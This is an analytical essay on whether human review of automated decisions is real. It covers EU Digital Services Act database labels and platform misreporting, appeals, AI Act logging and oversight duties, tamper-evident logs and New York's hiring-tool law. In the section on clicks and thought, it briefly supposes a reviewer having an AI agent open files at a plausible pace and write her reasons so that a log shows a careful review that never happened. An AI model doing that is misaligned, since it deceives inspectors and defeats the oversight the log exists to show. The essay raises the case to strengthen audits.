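Some AI output is hard to review even for someone with plenty of time. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI automates the analytical work itself, which erodes the oversight that is supposed to contain it. Suppose a language model summarises a 200-page case file and leaves out the suspect's alibi. A reviewer can discover the omission only by reading the file, which is the work the model was meant to save. On this argument, fully reviewing the output of general-purpose AI takes about as much work as doing the task without it, so firms will almost always accept a less thorough review.

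Testers can plant errors to find out whether a reviewer has checked the source material. If a tester deletes an alibi from an accurate summary of a case file, only a reviewer who goes back to the file can notice. But testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and they need cases where people agree on what a good summary must contain.

The usual reply is that people don't need to check everything. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes automating low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that referring every action to a person can be less safe than referring fewer, because each request makes the reviewer a little more careless about the next approval. This result doesn't come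 from an experiment with people, but it fits what happened to Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

Selective review depends on software or a person to pick out the risky cases, and an error in a case that looks safe will get through. A random sample, like the one for estimating the software's error rate, avoids that problem. If the lender had people decide 5% of its applications (250 a day) from scratch, it would need about eight clerks and would soon notice if the software got much worse.

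Whether sampling is enough depends on the purpose of the cap. Sampling may keep errors down better than having exhausted clerks approve everything, but the other 4,750 applicants each day would still get a decision that no person had reviewed. If the law bans solely automated decisions and no exception applies, each of those decisions breaks it, even if the software was right. A cap that lets software alone decide up to 95% of cases would allow them.

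## Content moderation: platforms reporting their own automation

If a law lets software alone decide up to 95% of cases, somebody has to count those cases, and the cheapest way is to ask the firms. The EU does this on a very large scale. Its main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires a platform that removes a post to state whether it used software to do so.

Platforms have less reason than Uber or the hypothetical lender to lie about whether a decision was automated. The DSA allows them to remove posts by software alone, so they risk little by admitting it. An admission could still cause them legal trouble if they suspend someone's business account, since Article 22 of the GDPR might apply. The DSA forbids solely automated decisions only at the next stage, when the platform decides a user's complaint about the removal.

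### From a removed photo to a public record

Suppose a platform removes a user's holiday photo for nudity. Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the platform to send her a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the rule she broke and, where applicable, whether software found the photo or helped make the decision. Under Article 24, the platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

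If a user complains about a moderation decision, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means". If the complaint fails, the user can turn to a certified out-of-court dispute body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

The platform must also publish a report at least once a year, or twice a year if the platform is very large. Article 15 requires the report to include the number of complaints, the median time the platform took to decide them and how many decisions it reversed. The report must also give indicators of the software's accuracy and possible error rate.

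Article 20 allows no fully automated decisions on complaints, but its wording leaves room for nominal sign-off. A manager can supervise a complaints department without reading any complaints. The words "not solely" require more than supervision, but they don't specify how much a person has to contribute.

### What platforms put in the database

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions fully automated. By their account, a person played at least some part in the other 12 million or so a day. Spending 30 seconds on each of these would take about 12,500 people working eight hours a day. That is plausible for 367 platforms together, so the total alone doesn't show that any platform misreported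 its automation.

The 43% also says little about social media. Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, mostly about product listings, according to Maynard, in *DSA statements of reasons*. The labels of individual platforms are more informative. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. Five of the platforms show how much the labels differ:

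| Platform | Statements | Labels in the database | The platform's own report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | A broadly similar share |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated | A very high share solely automated |
| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
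| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | 20.9 million actions on its own initiative, none of them in the database |

Facebook and TikTok both moderate content on a huge scale, yet one reports that software alone makes nine in ten decisions and the other reports that it makes none. A real gap that large is hard to believe, so the difference probably comes mostly from how each platform defines "fully automated".

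Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used the label "partly automated" since the database opened. In 2023 it reported that it had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content from Facebook in 159 days, or 94% of all the content it removed. Yet it labelled none of its decisions in the database fully automated. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, suggest that Meta may have chosen "partly automated" because its staff assess how accurate the software is. The law firm Weltman won its case with similar reasoning. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci disagree with Meta's choice, since no human takes part in the removal itself.

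### Manual decisions that don't look manual

The database has no field for review time, but each statement includes the dates of the post and of the platform's decision, and the database records when the statement arrived. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci used these dates to check 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days, which ended in early January 2024.

X had filed about 466,000 of them, and in every one it stated that it had used no automation and had acted on the day the user posted the content. Ten people could have handled that many posts at one minute per post. But users often report a post days after it appears, and no other platform always acted on the same day. Even TikTok, which labelled 92% of its decisions fully automated, acted on the same day only 89% of the time. In its own report for a partly overlapping period, X attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and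 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automation.

Something in X's statements must therefore be wrong, but outsiders can't tell what. X may have hidden its use of software, or it may have filled in the dates and the automation field with default values, in which case we can't learn from the statements whether a person or software made each decision. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its content moderation. In the second half of 2025, X still labelled practically all its decisions manual and same-day.

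YouTube's statements contained a different anomaly, a spike of 732,400 decisions on 5 October 2023, compared with a daily median of 112,800. Almost all of them disabled ads, and YouTube labelled them as made without automation. At 30 seconds per ad, that many decisions would take more than 6,100 hours, or about 760 people working eight-hour shifts. Trujillo and colleagues considered this implausible. An innocent explanation is that a few employees banned some large advertisers and software then disabled all their ads. The label would then be misleading for all but a handful of the decisions.

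TikTok, by contrast, reported more automation in the database than in its own report. It labelled 95% of removals in the database as automated but put the share at 45% in the report, which covered only September 2023.

The written reasons do little to show whether a person or a machine decided. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, including those of shops and app stores. Platforms have up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind a decision, but Google Shopping entered the same text in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, both stating only that the item broke the terms of use.

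AliExpress, a shopping platform, sometimes gave specific reasons, such as that a product looked confusingly similar to another company's logo. The other platforms may have had specific reasons too, but the database would contain the same sentence whether a moderator studied a post for ten minutes or software removed it instantly. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses large language models to map the database's categories to platforms' terms and conditions, but identifying the rule more precisely wouldn't show whether a person or software applied it.

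### A common template for the reports

Platforms used to publish their reports in different formats, so researchers had to copy out figures by hand to compare them with the database. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to collect data in a common format from 1 July 2025, and they published the first reports using it in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the categories now match those in the database, so anyone can use a computer program to look for contradictions between the reports and the database.

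The first comparison of platforms' own reports with the database found large gaps for some platforms. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it had taken against users' content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but only 170,000 were in the database. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and had filed 0.7 million. For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two counts were within 10% of each other. If most of a platform's decisions are missing from the database, the labels on the rest can't show how much of its moderation it automates.

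The automation figures could differ even when the counts agreed. YouTube's two counts for ads were almost identical, but it reported a much higher share of automated actions in its own report. The common template standardised the form but did not settle what "partly automated" means, and Trujillo and colleagues ask for explicit definitions.

The new reports also show that a weak system can have a high accuracy figure. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall for its automated moderation of users' content. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches, so on these figures it caught about 15 in every 10,000. Both figures can be true because, if 1.1% of items break the rules, the software can miss nearly all of them and still be right about the other 98.9%. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. A regulator who asked only for accuracy would learn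 almost nothing about how much the software leaves for people to catch.

Someone also has to decide which items count as errors. If a platform measures its software against its own moderators' decisions, a high score shows only that the two agree. When the moderators can see the software's suggestion and tend to follow it, they make the software look more accurate than it is.

### How long a moderator has

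The DSA makes very large platforms disclose how many moderators they have, but not how many items each moderator handles or how long a decision takes. Those two numbers made Cigna's reviews look bad.

The public figures aren't enough to derive a moderator's caseload. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators not assigned to a particular language and about 78 million actions taken on its own initiative in six months, including actions on ads. If these moderators took every action, each would have handled about 104 a day, with 4.6 minutes per action. That daily count is close to the legal limit for a Pap smear screener, and the pace seems quite comfortable.

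But the count leaves out everything the moderators reviewed and left online. If they removed one item in ten, they would have reviewed about 1,040 a day, with 28 seconds for each. However, software took many of the 78 million actions without them, which would give them more time. The public figures are therefore consistent with either careful or hurried review. X's headcount is also inconsistent, since it reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

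A moderator with enough time may still have little freedom to decide. Suppose her employer scores her on how often she agrees with an auditor, and she loses her bonus if the rate falls below 95%. When she sees a post that she considers satire but expects the auditor to call hate speech, she has a good reason to remove it. This resembles the planted errors in airport screening, except that people can reasonably disagree about whether a post is satire but not about whether an object is a gun. Such scores make moderators more consistent, which users may want, but they also penalise the independent judgement that human review is supposed to add. If the auditor starts from the software's answer, the moderator effectively has to predict that answer.

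A regulator could ask for the scoring rules and for the cases in which a moderator and an auditor disagreed, neither of which is in the database or the published reports. If the auditor sided with the software in nearly all of those cases, moderators would soon learn to do the same.

### Does a person read the appeal?

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures in eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The ban on solely automated decisions applies to these complaints, so the workload matters. At one minute per complaint, platforms would have needed about 700 full-time reviewers over the two years, and at five minutes about 3,400. Large platforms could afford this, so the number of complaints doesn't rule out human review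 the way the number of denials did at Cigna.

The reversals are a much better sign than the 0.58% of results that Polish counsellors changed. A platform that reverses 30% of contested decisions is evidently doing more than confirming them, but it could be running a slower, more accurate model on every contested post, and the public figures would look the same. The median time for deciding complaints has a similar weakness. A median of five seconds would be damning, but a platform can avoid it by delaying automated replies until the next day.

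In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram don't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). Users reportedly couldn't explain why they disagreed or provide evidence (CADE, *EU Commission finds Meta and TikTok may have breached transparency rules*). According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, Commission officials had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, and one official said that people whose Facebook page was blocked had great difficulty appealing. Meta could still respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

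If the Commission is right, the appeals would be of limited use even if a person read every one. A photographer might want to explain that a photo shows a sculpture, or a journalist that she quoted a slur to criticise it. Without that explanation, the reviewer has little information beyond the post and the rules, which the software already had.

Dispute bodies can look at the post themselves, if the platform sends it. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of which it could accept. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down its decisions:

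| Decision | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the platform's favour, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Against the platform, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Against the platform by default, because it sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Platforms therefore lost 88% of these disputes, but most of those losses don't show whether the original decision was right. The centre's first report similarly said it had overturned more than three quarters of decisions, but RTÉ noted that about two thirds of those were defaults.

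In the cases where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 63% for posts that platforms had left up despite a report, 52% for posts they had removed and 35% for suspended accounts. As with appeals against insurance denials, these figures aren't the platforms' general error rate. Dispute bodies also overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in the more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they examined in the first half of 2025, according to Stieffatre, a journalist at Agence Europe.

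The missing content may be better evidence of how platforms handle appeals. When a user disputes a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that led to it. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't locate the post, although the user had supplied all the details the centre and the platforms had agreed on. In other cases they sent the user's profile bio, which was of little use, or argued that the dispute fell outside the DSA.

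To properly review a user's complaint about a suspension, an employee has to see the post that caused it. If the platform doesn't provide that post when asked a few months later, there is some reason to doubt that anyone looked at it. But the platform may have deleted the post in the meantime, or may not want to cooperate with a body whose decisions it can ignore. Appeals Centre Europe writes that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the content, and its figures don't distinguish between the two.

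A platform that sends nothing to a dispute body loses by default, as Uber did in Amsterdam, but it pays little more than the fee and can keep the account closed. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups about harmful posts, and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. A default decision would be far more useful if it required the platform to restore the account or show a regulator the record of its review.

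### Reporting hours as well as labels

Even a truthful label would leave out most of what matters about a review. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applied ten questions to the database's format and found that a reader can't re-derive a decision from a statement. The paper doesn't call this a defect, because the database exists for transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. But "not automated" can therefore describe a moderator who weighed the context of a post or one who clicked "remove" without looking. To tell them apart, an authority would need a decision log that shows what the moderator saw and did.

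The lender with three clerks could easily meet a duty like this by labeling all 5,000 of its daily decisions "partly automated". Because a clerk did click on each one, the label would be hard to prove false, and the published total would look unremarkable.

A more useful report would also state how many hours people spent on the decisions under each label. The lender would have to report 24 hours for 5,000 decisions, and any journalist could calculate that each took about 17 seconds. Platforms already count their moderators for the DSA, so this would add fairly little work. To avoid the problem with YouTube's figures, they would also have to report how many posts they left up and include the hours spent on them.

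A firm that inflated its hours would need payroll records to match. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes checking the database and the published reports against platforms' internal data. Outsiders can already compare the database with the reports, and have done so for free. Checking them against internal data requires access to the firm, and a regulator with few inspectors could start with the platforms whose public figures make the least sense.

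## The EU AI Act's logging duties: what a record can prove about who decided

A regulator who checks a firm's internal data can only use what the firm recorded. The EU's AI Act will require records for "high-risk" systems, which include software for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. But these records mainly cover how the software behaved, and for most uses the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to record what the human reviewer did.

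### What the Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep these logs as far as the logs are under their control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* puts the minimum period for providers at six months, unless other laws set a different one, and the same minimum applies to deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

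The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". It doesn't list time, although a court could interpret "support" to include it.

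None of this caps the number of decisions an AI can make. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, distinguishes a person who must take part in every decision from one who monitors the system and can step in. In its reading, Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require the first and Article 14 of the AI Act the second. Suppose a supervisor at the hypothetical lender watches a dashboard and changes three of the day's 5,000 decisions. If she is competent and can stop the software, the lender might comply with Article 14 while making 4,997 solely automated decisions. The GDPR still applies to those decisions, so a log that helps the lender show compliance with the AI Act could also be used as evidence against it under the GDPR.

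The paper argues that well-designed monitoring may protect people better than requiring a person to click to approve decisions, which is plausible if the aim is to catch errors. It adds that someone who approves every decision without real judgement isn't an overseer, so the lender's three clerks would be of little use under either law.

### Names for a face match, none for a refused loan

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

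Two names in a log don't prove two reviews, as Uber's pair of reviewers in Kraków showed. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to an extract from the Act's preamble on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. EU or national law can also lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The logging duty refers to the same two-person check, so it's unclear whose names the police would have to log when the rule is lifted.

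The Act has no such list for credit, hiring and benefits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these logs should cover the human's part anyway, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight and don't appear in a record of inputs, outputs and errors. It proposes fields to record when a person checked the work, when authority passed between person and system, and who owned the final decision.

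*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads Article 12 more narrowly. On this reading, a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and the stronger argument for a richer record comes from Article 14, because a log that omits human oversight can't show that the oversight was effective. This seems closer to the text, since the Act explicitly requires a record of the reviewer's identity for only one type of system.

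If the lender's scoring software sends its recommendation to a separate loan-management program, where a clerk clicks "approve", the scoring software's log has no record of the clerk. The lender probably has a record of the click somewhere, but the six-month retention minimum covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates.

### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but left the articles on logging and oversight unchanged.

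| System | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Most listed uses, such as credit, hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row could matter for years. A provider that first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. A lender could therefore buy it in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Lenders would also have a reason to avoid major upgrades, though most will probably change systems anyway to get better software.

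Technical standards will largely determine what the logs contain. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released its draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment in May 2026. It lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which would leave companies about six months to adapt.

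The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An engineer could verify both without knowing who approved a refusal. The draft's table of contents has only one heading about people involved in review, in the part on remote biometric identification. Another clause covers events that help the deployer monitor the system, and these could include overrides.

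The European draft builds on an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical standards, announced in 2025 that AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive round of comments, in which case the comments are held for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the European logging standard skips the vote, a consumer group that asks for the log to include reviewers' actions may have to wait for the second edition.

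The Commission must also write guidelines on applying the articles on logging and oversight. The 2026 regulation sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law, but none for the guidelines on logging and oversight. The Commission could use them to settle the dispute about Article 12, e.g. by treating every human approval or override as an event that firms must log.

### Two entries for one refusal

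Suppose a benefits agency refuses a woman's application for housing benefit. The agency's log might contain a single line:

> 14 March, 10:42:07. Case 7731, housing benefit refused. Approved by user 14.

A more detailed log of the same review could look like this:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:31:15 | User 14 opens the case |
| 10:31:40 to 10:38:20 | Views the application, a bank statement and the applicant's letter |
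| 10:39:05 | Records her first view, with the recommendation hidden: refuse |
| 10:39:06 | Sees the software's recommendation: refuse, and fine the applicant €500 for undeclared savings |
| 10:42:07 | Refuses the benefit and removes the fine. Reason: savings of €11,400 exceed the €10,000 limit, but the applicant declared them in her letter |

An inspector could learn very different amounts from the two:

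| Question | Short entry | Detailed entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approved the refusal? | Whoever used account 14 | Whoever used account 14 |
| How long was the case open? | Unknown | 10 minutes 52 seconds |
| Did the reviewer form a view of her own first? | Unknown | Yes, if nobody had told her the recommendation |
| Did she change anything? | Unknown | Yes, she removed the fine |
| Did she read the letter? | Unknown | Probably, because her reason depends on it |
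| Was the refusal correct? | Unknown | The inspector can check the savings against the bank statement |

The short entry could describe either this careful review or a click after two seconds. An agency that keeps only short entries may therefore be unable to defend reviewers who did their job, so a detailed log also benefits an honest deployer. Uber had a similar difficulty in Amsterdam, whatever its reviewers did.

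Existing advice doesn't always ask for enough. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, to log the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. An entry could contain all four even if the approver's sign-off was only nominal. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart isn't proof of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with stated decision authority, the trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of these describe how the agency meant oversight to work, so an inspector would still need the detailed entry to find out what user 14 did with case 7731.

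### Calculating from the log

Suppose an inspector extracts six of user 14's cases from another morning:

| Case | Opened | Decided | Her first view | Software | Her decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9:00:00 | 9:12:00 | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| B | 9:12:00 | 9:20:00 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | 9:20:00 | 9:34:00 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| D | 9:34:00 | 9:34:20 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
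| E | 9:34:20 | 9:34:40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| F | 9:34:40 | 9:45:00 | Pay | Pay | Pay |

She spent only 20 seconds each on D and E, both refusals, although her average looks reasonable at 7.5 minutes (six cases in 45 minutes). The inspector should read those two files first. The cases may be simple, e.g. if the applicants live outside the area.

She overrode the software once, in case A, so her override rate is one in six, or about 17%. The column with her first view shows that she initially disagreed with the software in two cases, A and C, and gave way in C. Without that column, C would look like ordinary agreement. She may have noticed her own mistake or deferred to the software, and her written reason could help to tell which. If she gave way in 95 of 100 cases where she initially disagreed, the inspector would have good grounds to suspect automation bias, unless the software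 usually turned out to be right.

The inspector can learn some of this from a log that records only user numbers and approval times. He can still see that she approved D 20 seconds after C, and E 20 seconds after D. Unless she had read those files earlier and approved them together, she can't have spent longer than that on either. Approving files in batches matters less over a whole day, because the number she approves that day limits her average review time, as it did for Cigna's doctors. User numbers and approval times are therefore enough to expose the worst cases of nominal sign-off, although they can't show that a review was good.

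### Clicks and thought

Even the detailed log records only what happened on the screen, so it can't prove that anyone read an open file. User 14 could have an AI agent open the documents at a plausible pace and write the reason for her. Her log would then look better than that of a conscientious colleague who reads quickly and writes badly.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Confirming that a log exists is one of the simplest. Planting errors for reviewers to catch is closer to an experiment, and a detailed log makes the results more informative. If a reviewer misses an error planted in a bank statement, the log can show whether she skipped the check by never opening the statement. If she did open it, the agency may need to look at her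 training or the layout of the screen.

### Making changes to the log visible

The firm under investigation usually holds the log and often chooses what goes into it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that whoever controls the servers can edit ordinary logs unnoticed, and that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof ones. Its author has been building a tool that signs log entries cryptographically, so he has an interest in the problem, but the weakness is real. A lender that expects an inspection could use a single command to change the recorded length of all its 17-second reviews to ten minutes.

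Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same one. The system calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

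If the lender later changes entry 300, fingerprint 300 no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. But the lender could recalculate the whole chain in a few seconds, so it has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the firm, such as the regulator, at the end of each day. An inspector can later recalculate the chain from the lender's log and compare the result with the fingerprint the regulator received. The regulator needs to store only one line of text a day for each firm, and can't read any applicant's data from it.

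This protects an entry only after it joins the chain. If the lender's software adds nine minutes to every review before saving it, the chain will preserve the false times. The lender could also never record inconvenient events. An inspector can look for false or missing entries by comparing the log with records from other systems, such as the server that stores applicants' documents. If the log contains 5,000 views of bank statements but the server delivered only 40, the log is wrong.

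### Six months is short

People often complain late, and cases take years. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's account closures more than two years after the last closure. A company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them all before the ruling, unless another rule or a court order required it to keep them.

The Act's time limits don't match either. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, will supervise some high-risk systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, it will have five years from an infringement to impose a fine. It can order a company to retain data, but the order can't restore a log the company has already deleted.

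The six months are a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft CEN standard would make firms keep its logs for longer, until someone can identify the harm and its cause. It isn't obvious whether a refused loan counts as irreversible harm.

Privacy is a better reason than storage costs for a short retention period, because the entries contain details of applicants' finances. Storage costs little. If each of the lender's entries takes up two kilobytes, about a page of text, 5,000 entries a day come to 2.5 gigabytes over 250 working days, which would fit on a phone. To protect privacy, a firm could delete the financial details after six months and keep the times, the recommendation and the reviewer's actions for five years. That would preserve the review times and override rates, but not the evidence needed to check whether a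 particular refusal was right.

### Watching the reviewers

A log that can expose a careless firm also records nearly everything a clerk does at work. Her manager could use it to rank clerks by speed, which would give her a good reason to rush, or to question every override until she stops making them. The Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them at work, but that requirement may not cover a clerk who reviews a system's decisions about other people.

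An agency could reduce this risk by giving managers only team averages and reserving individual entries for inspections and complaints about particular cases. It could also ban managers from using review time as a performance target, just as the Pap smear rules forbid using a screener's maximum number of slides as one. Someone outside the team would still have to check individual results occasionally, because team averages can hide the worst clerks, as pooled test scores can.

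### What electronic logs did for truck safety

American truck drivers went through a similar change. Federal rules generally limit freight drivers to 11 hours of driving after ten hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. From December 2017, most of them had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

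In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021), Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied the effects by comparing small trucking companies with large ones, most of which had already installed such devices. Violations of the hours rules fell, especially at small companies. The drop is fairly convincing because the devices made violations harder to hide, which alone would have raised the count. But accidents at the small companies didn't fall, and their drivers seem to have driven less safely, for instance by speeding more often, probably to make up for lost time.

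Accidents are rare and have many causes, so the study can't rule out a small benefit. But the devices were much better at enforcing the hours rule than at preventing accidents, because drivers under pressure could save time in a way the rule didn't cover. Similarly, a benefits agency that requires ten logged minutes per case but leaves its targets unchanged might get the ten minutes without getting better decisions. Its log would also be a less direct measure, because the truckers' device measured driving through the engine, while a clerk's log can only measure how long a file was open.

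## Hiring tools: employers who decide for themselves whether the rule applies

Duties to keep logs, report figures or pay for an audit bind only the firms that the law covers. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. An employer who says that its recruiters decide can treat itself as exempt from the whole law, without having to tell anyone, even if the recruiters only sign off on the tool's choices.

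### A yearly check for bias

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Under DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

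The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has met its duty under this law, although it could still face a discrimination claim under another.

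The law therefore doesn't cap AI decisions. It lets software reject every applicant without a person seeing any of them, and the auditor doesn't have to find out whether a recruiter looked at anyone. But the employer's duties depend on how much the software decides, so the city has to find that out, just as a regulator enforcing a cap would.

### How much weight is too much

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer

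- relies only on its output and considers nothing else,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers can use identical software and have different duties. Suppose both give the software's score a weight of 40%. If one gives the recruiter's rating and a written test 30% each, it needs an audit because the score has the largest weight. If the other gives the recruiter's rating the remaining 60%, it doesn't need one.

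A score's official weight may have little to do with how much it affects the outcome. Suppose the second employer's software gives scores from 20 to 95, while a hurried recruiter rates everyone between 70 and 80. The software's scores can then separate two applicants by up to 30 points (40% of 75), and the recruiter's ratings by at most 6 (60% of 10). The final ranking will mostly follow the software, even though the policy gives the recruiter more weight.

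Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, writes that as long as human managers play the predominant role, employers can properly note that the law doesn't cover them. Bills in the state legislature proposed to close this gap and to let applicants sue employers as well as the tools' developers and vendors.

### What silence means

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues gave 155 Cornell University students up to 30 minutes per employer to search for the audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

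The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It may also send its notices by email, or have put the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these are violations. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for such cases, where public information doesn't show whether the employer complies.

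The researchers also asked employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well be right, since recruiters at many firms do read the applications. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York because of the law. Other employers published statements that they don't rely solely on automated tools. That isn't enough for an exemption, because the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other factor.

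The sample consisted of employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. Later searches found more audits, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the University of Pennsylvania, collected all the audits they knew of from the law's first 16 months, for a total of 116.

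Businesses normally decide for themselves, at first, whether a regulation applies to them. A restaurant does this with food safety rules, but a visiting inspector can see whether it serves raw fish. In hiring, neither a rejected applicant nor a city official looking at the employer's website can see whether a recruiter or a ranking produced the rejection.

### Audits that the employer commissions

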